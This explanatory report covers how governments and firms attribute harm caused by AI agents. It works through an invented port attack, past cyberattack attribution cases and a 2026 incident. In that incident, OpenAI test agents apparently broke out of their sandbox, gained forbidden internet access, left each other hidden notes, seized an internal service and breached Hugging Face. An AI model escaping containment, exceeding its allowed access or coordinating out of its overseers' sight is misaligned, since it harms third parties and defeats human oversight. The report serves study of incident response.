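# Who did it? Attributing harmful AI actions to autonomous systems, criminals or states

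## What are the possible answers when an AI causes harm and nobody knows who is behind it?

Attribution means working out who is responsible for a harmful event and how certain that conclusion is. Governments and security firms have long done this for computer intrusions, where the culprit was a criminal, a state or somebody in between. AI agents add another possibility, because they can do damage that nobody asked for. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. When an agent causes harm across a border, the government of the affected country has to decide whether the agent acted by itself, a criminal directed it, or another state was behind it.

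An invented case shows what goes into that decision. One Sunday night, the cranes stop at the largest container port in the imaginary country of Norvia because an intruder has broken into the port's scheduling system and wiped the records that match containers to ships. Engineers can tell that the intruder was an AI agent because it tried hundreds of ways in at once, kept going for thirty hours and left its working notes behind, but they cannot tell whose it was. They want to identify its operator, the person or organisation that ran the agent and set its task. Norvia's ministers also want to know whether the operator had a sponsor, meaning a state that directed, funded or knowingly sheltered it.

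The engineers have some indicators, which are traces an intrusion leaves, such as a network address, a file, an account name or the use of a stolen password. The agent worked through a rented server in Kestria, a neighbour that disputes a sea boundary with Norvia. It logged in with a maintenance contractor's password, and some of its files have Kestrian names. But anyone can rent a server in Kestria, and the file names could be a false flag, evidence planted to make an act look like someone else's. Kestria may also have hired outsiders to give itself plausible deniability, so that it could deny the act and nobody could prove it wrong.

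A company may hold better evidence. If the agent ran on a model that a company hosts, the company has developer logs, which record the model's instructions, written reasoning and actions. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no provider has these records.

On Monday some ministers propose knocking out a Kestrian government network as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that international law allows a state to take in response to another state's wrongful act. If Kestria wiped the records, this may be lawful and may discourage a repeat. If it did not, Norvia will have attacked a neighbour because of a misattribution, which means blaming the wrong party or the wrong kind of party. Kestria might well hit back, which would be an escalation, a step that makes a conflict wider or more violent.

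### Machine, operator, state

"Who did it?" can have several true answers at once. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Hoover Institution, 2016) distinguishes the machine an attack came from, the person who launched it and the party ultimately responsible. For an AI agent, the corresponding questions are which machines and which model acted, who operated them, and which state, if any, was behind the operator.

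Lin gives the example of an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, which a man in Greece has taken over. He is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of the group is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service, and the officer mentioned over dinner that something at that facility was giving him trouble. Investigators could find the woman's computer without identifying the man in Greece. Even if they identified him, Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for blaming Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Forensic evidence cannot settle which of them is "ultimately responsible", because that is a legal and political judgement.

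The same gaps exist in Norvia. Identifying the model the agent used tells the engineers little, since millions of people may use the same one. If the developer then finds the account, somebody may have stolen it or opened it under a false name. One person may also control many agents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It gained more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days, and about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of nearly ninety accounts each.

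Even tracing the damage to an account is hard. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees only what the agent did in the outside world, while the company hosting the model sees only the account and the model's inputs and outputs, so neither can link the damage to the account alone.

Further up, investigators can lack the documents they need to establish responsibility. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, similarly divide AI-initiated cyber operations into whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. They hold that a finding at one level does not establish a finding at another. Their example is NotPetya, malware that did an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries in 2017. They treat the technical link to Russia as resolved by a US indictment of six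 military intelligence officers, but who authorised the spread beyond Ukraine remains undocumented. One drawback of their scheme for Norvia is that it starts with which state's system acted, and Norvia does not yet know whether any state's did.

Clues to the three layers can arrive in any order. Lin notes that a spy in a foreign leader's office could report that the leadership had ordered an intrusion, and such a report might come in while engineers were still tracing servers. Lin thinks the report could well be conclusive when combined with the technical evidence, but that no single source is enough to determine the responsible party.

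### What "autonomous" means, and what it does not

People use "autonomous" to describe both how an attack ran and where it came from, but an attack can easily be autonomous in one sense and not the other. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports an attack that was autonomous only in how it ran. The tools succeeded on their own, but the hackers had chosen to attack. For the purpose of blame, "autonomous action" means only harmful conduct by an AI agent that no person ordered or intended.

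Many of the unclear cases involve vague instructions. In a story from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system works out for itself that it can do so by hacking hundreds of bank accounts. The man did not ask it to steal. Chocron and colleagues sort such cases by whether the operator sought the harmful outcome, and they leave open whether an operator who did not seek it is still responsible. That seems right, because the man may have been careless even if the theft is classed as autonomous.

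Another possible answer is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its limits and its operator cannot promptly stop or correct it. Published definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) requires that the operator can no longer prevent or constrain the unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. A September 2025 US Senate bill quoted in that paper also counts a system that merely operates beyond its intended scope. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines three grades: "Deviation" for harm below the level of a national emergency, "Bounded" for great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "Strict" for human extinction.

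An agent can therefore do harm that nobody ordered while its operator can still switch it off. In principle, a state could also order an attack and then find that it could not call the agent back. If Kestria's ambassador tells Norvia "we lost control of an AI system", Norvia still does not know who started it. Norvia would do better to ask what the agent's task was, whether it is still running, and whether anyone can stop it.

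### Pure cases and mixed ones

The three simplest answers are an autonomous system, criminals or a state. An agent that a shipping firm set to find faster unloading slots may have broken into the port's system to get them and wrecked the records in the process. A gang may have wiped the records and be about to ask for money. Or Kestria's military intelligence may have wanted the port shut during the boundary dispute. Real events can also mix these explanations, and four mixtures deserve separate treatment.

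A state's agent may exceed its orders. Kestria tells its agent to copy the shipping records and leave, but the agent destroys them. Kestria ordered the intrusion, but nobody ordered the damage. Lin discusses a close parallel at sea. If a warship fires on another country's ship in peacetime, the victim holds the warship's government responsible, and that government must show that the captain was acting alone. It might prosecute him, pay reparations, or share his orders and the ship's message traffic. Kestria has no captain to prosecute, and handing over its developer logs, the nearest thing to the message traffic, would confirm that it was spying. The presumption that the government is responsible also works partly because warships carry national markings, which agents lack.

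Criminals may run a stolen or downloaded model whose developer, possibly Kestrian, had nothing to do with the attack. An investigation that stops after tracing the attack to "a Kestrian model" would then identify the wrong culprit. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that people can use and modify open models with little oversight. Chocron and colleagues propose tracing agents through the records of the companies that host models, but exclude agents whose models run on the operator's own machines.

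The agent may have escaped from a private laboratory. The operator is then a company that meant no harm, and its government may learn of the attack from the news. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) describes the legal question this raised as untested. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rogue agent has a lineage, running back to the laboratory that built it and the setting that gave it freedom to act. Investigators can trace this lineage early on, but the link weakens as the agent acquires its own servers.

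Finally, a state may tolerate criminals. Lin borrows a scale from the cyber-policy scholar Jason Healey. At the lowest level, a state prohibits hacking but cannot enforce the ban. At successively higher levels, it tolerates hacking, encourages it, directs it, or conducts it with its own forces. A state can also be at different levels for different acts, for instance by spying freely while forbidding destructive attacks. Lin found no international agreement on the level at which a state becomes responsible. If a state that "knowingly shelters" criminals counts as a sponsor, sponsorship begins at about the second level, toleration, and excludes a government that would stop the gang if it could. Legal tests of state responsibility set their own thresholds.

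### Why the answer matters

Who or what a government needs to identify depends on what it wants to do. According to Lin, to stop the damage it must find the machine; to prosecute, the person; and to deter the next attack, the party ultimately responsible. In a crisis exercise that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran for RAND (*Infinite Potential*, 2025), participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

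| Who was behind it | What response fits | What happens if this answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the agent acted autonomously | Contain the agent; get the developer to cut off its access and open its logs | A gang or hostile state escapes blame and can try again |
| A criminal operator | Police work: seize servers, freeze money, arrest people | Police hunt for a gang that may not exist while the agent keeps running |
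| A state sponsor | Diplomacy, sanctions, countermeasures or, at the extreme, force | The victim punishes an innocent state, which may retaliate |
| A state whose agent exceeded its orders | Get the state's help to stop the agent, then confront it over the intrusion | The victim negotiates over an accident when the damage was the purpose |

Containing the agent makes sense in every row, so Norvia can begin before it knows the answer. It should begin early, since Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail once an AI system has gained significant control over resources. Lin observes that cutting off one machine may help only for a while if the attacker has others. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the developer can do more by suspending the account the agent depends on. Norvia may need help from the developer or the developer's government, so it has a reason to be careful about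 accusing either of them in the first few hours.

### What is new

Chocron and colleagues concede that AI agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they use the same accounts and networks and leave much the same records.

AI agents make intent harder to infer. In ordinary hacking, Lin writes, attribution becomes a concern once investigators decide that an incident was foul play, and they often presume malice from the behaviour itself. That is reasonable with human intruders, because nobody steals a password, works through a port's network and wipes a database by mistake. An AI agent can do all of that in pursuit of a harmless task, so the same behaviour now shows that there was a break-in but no longer that anyone meant harm. Lin did allow that the perpetrator might be a program running autonomously, but only one that someone had set to do so.

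When an AI agent causes harm, the only party behind it may be a shipping firm that wanted faster unloading, and an investigator who traced every layer would then find no ill will. Malicious software has also gone further than its creators intended for decades. NotPetya may be an example, since nobody outside Russia can say whether anyone approved its worldwide spread, but even so, somebody wrote it to destroy data.

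Investigators have long asked who gains from an incident, but the answer is also less reliable as a clue when an AI agent may have acted by itself. Lin lists geopolitical tension and advantage among the clues to a culprit. An agent acting by itself need not serve anyone's interest, yet if a port closes during a boundary dispute, the closure will always seem to benefit someone. Investigators also cannot trace the agent's ideology, associates or communications network, because, as Bollinger and colleagues note, it has none.

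Investigators do have one advantage with AI agents over human intruders, who seldom write down their reasons. An agent's instructions and reasoning may survive in developer logs, which could show what the operator asked for. However, the party holding those logs may be the one under suspicion.

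## How do investigators attribute cyberattacks, and what has misled them?

If Norvia cannot get the developer logs, its engineers have to work from what the intruder left in the port's system, much as investigators did before AI agents existed. The best-known account of this work, *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), divides it into three levels. Technicians at the tactical level establish how the intrusion happened. Analysts at the operational level work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have run it. Senior officials at the strategic level judge who was responsible and why.

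A server log can show how an intruder got in but seldom why, so answers become less certain as investigators move from technical questions to questions of motive. For that reason, Rid and Buchanan think attribution is a matter of degree, and reject the common view that a case is either solved or unsolvable. They think how well a government can attribute an attack depends partly on the skill, money and time it puts in, which tends to depend on how much damage the attack did.

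### From traces to a suspect

The analysts Rid and Buchanan consulted distrusted checklists, and investigators move back and forth between steps, but the steps are easiest to understand in order.

Investigators begin by collecting indicators. Some are single facts, such as a network address, which may lead only to a hijacked machine, like the Arkansas computer in Lin's example. Power's *Joy Riders* describes how a British teenager broke into Rome Labs, a US Air Force research centre, in 1994 and used it to reach other targets. One was a Korean nuclear research institute, whose staff would have seen the intrusion coming from the US Air Force. American investigators did not know at first whether the institute was in North or South Korea, and Washington was then negotiating with the North over its nuclear programme. Within hours they learned that it was in the South. The teenager's accomplice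 disputes that the break-in in Korea succeeded. An attacker's habits are more useful indicators, such as sending junior staff a particular style of fake email and then making the same moves through the network each time.

Investigators then compare their indicators with those from earlier break-ins and group the cases that seem to share an author. This works because intruders reuse servers and software. A match is stronger evidence when fewer people could have the matching item. Some tools circulate so widely that two attacks using them may have nothing else in common. But Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared key parts with a later spying tool called Duqu, and those parts were not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both. Analysts give the resulting groups names such as APT1, for "advanced persistent threat".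 These names only label sets of similar cases, and investigators still have to connect the cases to people and an employer.

Targets and timing can help investigators work out who is behind an attack. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, and stolen military plans suggest spies. In one operation exposed in 2014, the hackers searched their victims' computers for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, they noted that the hackers' servers were active during Shanghai office hours and went quiet at lunchtime. An AI agent would not leave this clue, because it doesn't take lunch breaks. Investigators also ask who had the means to carry out the attack. To test Stuxnet, its makers probably needed centrifuges of the Iranian type, which few governments and no criminals could have got.

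Investigators also use secret intelligence, which Rid and Buchanan consider the main reason why states with strong spy agencies do better at attribution than companies. They give the example of Moonlight Maze, a spying campaign against the Pentagon, NASA and American universities that was discovered in 1998. Military investigators started from the traces in the victims' computers. They added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead pictures of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. They could blame the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after adding this material. The secret source can also be much simpler. In the Rome Labs case, investigators lost the technical trail in South American telephone networks. The Air Force asked its informants, and within a day and a half one of them produced an email exchange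 in which the teenager had given out his home phone number.

Finally, Rid and Buchanan want senior officials to challenge the conclusion by pressing for other explanations and, if the stakes are high enough, having a separate team repeat the whole analysis. To show why, they imagine Saudi investigators finding that a few Saudi Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the state oil company, Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had given the orders simply because they already distrusted Shia activists, even if no evidence led outside Saudi Arabia.

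### What different clues cost to fake

Rid and Buchanan call working hours and language traces easy to fake. Ranking the other kinds of evidence by what a forger would need gives roughly this order:

| Evidence, cheapest to fake first | What a forger needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language settings, file names, working hours | To change a setting or a schedule | Spanish slang in Careto, a spying tool exposed in 2014 |
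| Code that others have published | To copy it | File-wiping code in Olympic Destroyer (2018) |
| Hidden traces of how someone built a file | Specialist knowledge and no slips | A forged header in Olympic Destroyer |
| Servers that another group uses | To break into that group's servers | Turla's use of Iranian servers (disclosed 2019) |
| Code that nobody has published | To steal the original source code | Parts shared by Stuxnet and Duqu |
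| A hacker's real identity | To build a false life online, years ahead | Photographs that led from a hacker's nickname to a Chinese army building |
| Intercepted orders, informants, control of the attacker's own machines | To stage a deception inside one's own organisation, for listeners one may not know about | Moonlight Maze |

In Norvia's case, the Kestrian file names and the rented Kestrian server both belong in the first row.

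Governments seldom publish intelligence from intercepts or human sources. Cisco Talos, the threat-research team of the network-equipment company Cisco, observes that organisations with such intelligence may be the least likely to share what they know, because sharing could expose how they got it. A government may therefore reach its conclusion from evidence that is very hard to fake, then defend it in public with evidence that is fairly easy to fake. The conclusion may be correct even if the public case for it is thin.

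### How sure is "almost certainly"?

Because attribution is a matter of degree, analysts have to say how sure they are. Rid and Buchanan recommend using "words of estimative probability", a practice they trace to Sherman Kent, a pioneer of intelligence analysis.

Inside governments, these words have fixed meanings. On Britain's official scale, "almost certain" means a probability of about 95% or more. American agencies use a similar scale, on which "likely" covers roughly 55% to 80%. They rate confidence on a separate scale of low, moderate and high, which describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst with excellent sources might therefore say with high confidence that Kestria was only "likely" to be responsible. News reports tend to merge the two scales, and a reader who takes "high confidence" to mean 95% may be misreading it.

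These percentages are judgements by people who have compared the competing explanations. Nobody has a formula for deriving them from indicators, and Rid and Buchanan warn that mathematical models in this field can suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

### Solar Sunrise: teenagers who looked like Iraq

In February 1998, somebody broke into at least eleven US Defense Department systems while the United States was sending some 2,000 Marines to the Gulf because Iraq had blocked UN weapons inspectors. The intruders' route ran through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). The systems were unclassified, but the military relied on them for logistics and accounts, so an enemy would have had reason to attack them. Early in the search, John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton that the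 break-ins might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*.

Hamre later said that after about a week officials thought the intruders were "probably hackers", but that the overseas link kept them from being sure (*Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, a story from DVIDS, the US military's news service). Meanwhile, investigators were collecting records from the machines the intruders had passed through, including some at Harvard University, but legal limits on tracing slowed them down.

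Route Fifty's *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack* (1998) reported that the FBI searched the homes of two youths in Cloverdale, California, on 25 February. In one home, agents found a student in the middle of a computer break-in. Two 16-year-olds had carried out the intrusions into Defense Department systems under the guidance of an older teenager in Israel. The searches took place less than four weeks after the first known intrusion.

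The clues that pointed to Iraq were all genuine. The intrusions did pass through the Emirati provider, and they did coincide with the deployment. But the deployment was also why officials had Iraq in mind. If Washington had been quarrelling with someone else that month, they would probably have seen the provider as one more relay. The same thing could happen in Norvia, where ministers were thinking about Kestria before the cranes stopped.

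### NotPetya: a state attack that looked like a crime

NotPetya, the malware that caused vast damage when it spread on 27 June 2017, misled people in the opposite direction. It locked computers and displayed a demand for payment. *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'* (Meyer, 2018) explains that its name comes from a strain of ransomware that had been spreading since 2016. People therefore naturally assumed at first that criminals wanted money.

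That reading lasted about a day, until analysts at the Russian security firm Kaspersky and elsewhere found that the code on each victim's screen, which was supposed to identify the computer to the extortionists, was random. Nobody could have used it to work out a decryption key, so paying would not have helped. The ransom demand was only a few lines of text, and the program lacked the code that would have let the attackers unlock the computers of victims who paid.

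This finding ruled out the criminal explanation without identifying who was responsible. On 15 February 2018, less than eight months after the attack, the British government blamed Russia, and the White House did the same that day. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* contains two separate judgements. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Ministers then cited that assessment "and the broader context" in judging that the Kremlin was responsible. The agency's assessment includes an estimate of probability, whereas the ministers' judgement, an inference from the military to the political leadership, does not.

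The public saw little of the evidence. The Centre's notice, carried by Wired-Gov as *Russian military 'almost certainly' responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (2018), cited indicators of a high level of planning, research and technical capability, which would fit several states. The CIA had privately reached the same conclusion with "high confidence" by January 2018, SecurityWeek reported, citing documents obtained by The Washington Post. Secret intelligence presumably settled the matter inside governments.

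In October 2020, more than three years after the attack, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) gave more detail. It alleges which officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, built which pieces of malware, and that four of them made NotPetya components. Naming individuals is far riskier for prosecutors than blaming Russia, since a single wrong name could embarrass them. But these are accusations, and no court will test them unless the officers appear before one.

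### Olympic Destroyer: too many culprits

On 9 February 2018, as the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea began, malware knocked out the Games' Wi-Fi, website and ticketing. Within days, experts found signs in it pointing to at least three countries.

Much of this came from comparing code. The Israeli firm Intezer pointed to Chinese groups, partly because 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool that one of them had used. Cisco Talos replied that the Chinese tool was based on a program that anyone can download. Other features resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, including the habit of wiping only the first part of large files, but researchers had already described that habit publicly. The malware also resembled NotPetya. Microsoft announced that it had found a known attack technique inside the malware, then withdrew the claim a couple of days later.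 Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, named no culprit and suggested that such a mixture of clues might be a false flag.

Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, from Kaspersky's research site, reports that the best clue to who made the malware was forged. The file-wiping part of the malware contained a hidden record of the software used to build it, which perfectly matched a program by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, and nothing else in Kaspersky's collection. Some of the firm's researchers still had doubts, partly because the North Korean leader's sister was at the Olympic opening ceremony. When they checked the record against the malware, the two didn't fit. The record described a program built with a software kit from the late 1990s, but the malware contained code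 that only the 2010 version produces. Securelist concludes that somebody deliberately copied the record from a Lazarus file. The researchers also found a second copy of the malware with a genuine record, which the attackers seem to have forgotten to forge. That copy was apparently built in a hurry, an hour or two after the attack on nearby ski hotels began.

Anyone with the two files can repeat this check, so it matters little that Kaspersky is a Russian company and that its finding took suspicion off North Korea. But the finding did not show who was responsible. Kaspersky traced the attackers' servers from Argentina through a Bulgarian reseller to a contact address in Kazakhstan, and could trace them no further.

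Within weeks, two unnamed US officials told The Washington Post that Russian military spies had done it. Kaspersky dismissed the claim as unverifiable rumour. The first official public attribution came in October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack, when the US charged GRU officers and Britain also blamed the GRU. The indictment accuses two of the same men of building parts of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. If that is right, the resemblance to NotPetya was a real clue among the planted ones, but nobody could tell them apart in February 2018.

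Motive was little help in this case. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who wrote a book on the GRU hackers, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the first suspect to come to mind was North Korea, which is formally still at war with the South. Russia also had a motive, because Olympic officials had banned it from the Games for doping. Both motives seemed plausible at the time, but only Russia's pointed to the apparent culprit. Motive was also misleading in 1998, when Iraq had a strong one.

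Cisco Talos began its discussion of suspects from the premise that "The malware did not write itself, the incident did not happen by accident", which needed no argument in 2018.

### Turla: real Iranian tools in Russian hands

The makers of Olympic Destroyer forged a clue pointing to North Korea, but attackers can also use another group's real tools. In November 2017 the National Cyber Security Centre warned that Turla, a hacking group that the US Justice Department tied in 2023 to Russia's security service, the FSB, was using two spying tools, Neuron and Nautilus. Readers could reasonably take the tools for Turla's own, but in October 2019 the Centre and the US National Security Agency announced that they had very likely come from an Iranian group. Turla had broken into the Iranians' servers, taken their tools and used their existing access to reach victims.

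Turla's behaviour settled the question. It had been scanning networks for Iranian back doors, which whoever installed them would have had little need to do. On some machines, a tool installed from an address linked to the Iranian group was later used from an address linked to Turla. The agencies thought the Iranians almost certainly did not know that Turla was using their tools.

This case weakens evidence based on who owns the tools and servers used in an attack. An investigator who examined only one of those machines would have found genuine Iranian software controlled through genuine Iranian servers, with no forgery to detect. The mistake would have been to assume that the owner of the tools was the one using them, and it would be risky to assume the same about a Kestrian server in Norvia.

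### Naming a culprit in public

A government may be sure who carried out an attack and still not say so publicly. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) explains that American presidents used to name foreign states rarely, because an accusation was risky and seemed to demand a response. President Obama named states for three campaigns, and President Trump nearly matched that number in about a year. In its statement on NotPetya, the British government said it was attributing the attack publicly to show that Britain and its allies would not tolerate such activity.

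Some officials prefer to hint at who was responsible. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, described the attack on Saudi Aramco and a few paragraphs later brought up Iran's efforts in cyberspace. He did not connect the two, but the press did. Rid and Buchanan contrast this with the 2014 charges against the Chinese officers, which named individuals and victims. They argue that detail makes an accusation more credible and also improves it, because outside experts can then correct and extend the work.

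Publishing an attribution may show the accused how the accuser found out, and it also changes attackers' behaviour. After the security firm Mandiant exposed the Chinese group APT1 in February 2013, the group stopped its activity for 41 days and stayed less active than normal until nearly 160 days after the exposure. Careto's operators shut down within an hour of being exposed.

False accusations also have lasting effects. Cisco Talos warns that a guilty state can cite an outside expert's mistaken attribution to support its denial. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that attackers who plant false flags may not expect to fool intelligence services, which have other sources. They may instead aim to weaken public trust in attribution, so that governments find it harder to respond. On that view, Olympic Destroyer succeeded because several respectable firms contradicted each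 other in public, even if nobody believed for long that North Korea was guilty.

### The mistakes nobody has found

Rid and Buchanan are fairly optimistic about attribution, writing that "adversaries reliably make mistakes" and that governments have long attributed attacks successfully. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, agrees that much of the significant activity has been attributed, contrary to conventional wisdom. The four cases above seem to support this view, since investigators in each reached an answer that has held up so far.

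But we know about these cases because somebody noticed that the first answer was wrong or incomplete. FBI agents found teenagers at their keyboards. The forger of the Lazarus record copied it into a program that it did not fit, then forgot to add it to a second copy. Turla had to search for other hackers' back doors. A deception without such a slip would be recorded as a solved case and attributed to the wrong country. Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that the most convincing published evidence exists because some operator made an error or overlooked a trace, so their sample leans towards careless attackers. It also leaves out whatever intelligence agencies have found and kept secret, including any corrections to their own earlier judgements.

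Nobody outside government can check whether attributions rated "almost certain" are right 95% of the time. A weather forecaster can check 95% forecasts by counting how often it rained. The equivalent for cyberattacks would be a confession, a conviction or captured files, and most state cases end without any of these. Governments do not publish a record of how often their attributions were right, and they probably could not compile a reliable one.

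## What happened in 2026 when AI agents broke into companies and nobody knew whose they were?

The company responsible for one break-in in July 2026 did come forward, so outsiders can check the early guesses against the answer. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and said it did not know who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its own models had done it. Both companies have since published long accounts, which together show fairly exactly what each of them knew on which day.

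OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In it, an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. On 8 July some of them got onto the internet through a flaw in one of OpenAI's internal services. They then found credentials (passwords and access keys) that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to take over part of its network, and OpenAI did not find out for another week.

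### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, with help from AI that sorts through its security alerts. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company described an attack that an autonomous agent system had run from start to finish, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model the agent used, but thought the attacker had either tricked a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards or used an unrestricted open-weight one.

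Both guesses were wrong, though they were reasonable because criminals and states were already using AI agents in attacks. The agents ran inside OpenAI's own test system on two of its models, mainly a research prototype it never meant to release. Hugging Face had imagined someone taking a model and directing it at a target. It did not mention in its post that the model's maker might be running the model and might have given it a different target.

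Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. Its fuller account of 27 July, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, puts the total at about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company also recovered logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base, so it could follow the attack almost command by command. But those logs began at the outside machine, and only OpenAI had the records of who had started the agents and for what purpose.

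Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack log with hosted models from commercial providers, but they refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, and estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials in-house.

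The refusals probably did little to delay attribution in this case, because the log could not have identified the operator. They could matter more for a victim without the hardware to run a large model. The choice of model could also matter, because if the evidence had pointed towards a Chinese laboratory, or away from one, somebody would have noted that a Chinese model had analysed the log.

Some clues did suggest a laboratory. After OpenAI came forward, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, as Computer Weekly's *Hugging Face ‘hacker’ was rogue OpenAI model* reports. His colleague Thomas Wolf told The Wall Street Journal that the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for things a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days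 to tell Hugging Face*. Each clue also had another plausible reading:

| Clue | What it meant | What else it could have meant |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was unusually capable | A leading laboratory's newest model | A state with a strong model of its own |
| It went for cybersecurity test data | An agent trying to pass a test | A spy agency collecting hacking know-how |
| It seemed to run on security-research software | A laboratory's experiment | Any attacker using similar software |
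| The main attack came at a weekend | OpenAI's tests happened to be running | An attacker waiting until staff had gone home |

Delangue described the suspicion only after the answer became public, so it is hard to know how strong it had been. On 16 July, the theory that a spy agency was responsible would have persuaded many people.

### What OpenAI could see

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the company learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's post. It contacted Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had reached its data.

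By then the company had been getting warnings about its agents since late May. That month, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant only to supply them with software. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed some of this and also found that agents had internet access, which the company had forbidden. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and closed the security holes they knew about. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

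Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the agents' message board or grasp what it meant. So different people at OpenAI knew different parts of what was happening, and nobody had worked out that its agents were breaking into other companies.

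CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story from September, cites researchers who found that OpenAI agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site for flaws as early as May. OpenAI's own report confirms that agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials that month, but OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

### What joined the two investigations

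On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking its own research network. This activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and responders at first saw no connection between the two. They began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.

While OpenAI's responders were working out what the agents had done, they found that the agents had stored files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after its own intruder. It then reported that its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*,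 reconstructs the exchange from a talk OpenAI gave in August.

None of the three matches would have been conclusive alone. The agents had picked up many of their credentials in public places, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. OpenAI wrote only that the shared credentials made it possible that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The server name was weaker evidence still, because someone who had hacked OpenAI or wanted to embarrass it could have left it there. But an unrelated intruder would have had to hold the same credentials, use the same storage account and leave traces of the same server, all in the same few days. OpenAI could then check its own records of what its agents had done.

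Neither company could have made the match alone. Hugging Face had the server name, but only OpenAI had the records behind it, and OpenAI did not know they described a break-in at another company. The match also depended on luck, because OpenAI might not have checked if the agents had left its own network alone on 19 July. Hugging Face might then still be looking for a criminal.

OpenAI and Hugging Face at first gave different public accounts of how the intruder got in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report includes both, so each company had probably described part of the same attack. A government trying to persuade sceptical allies would have found the discrepancy awkward.

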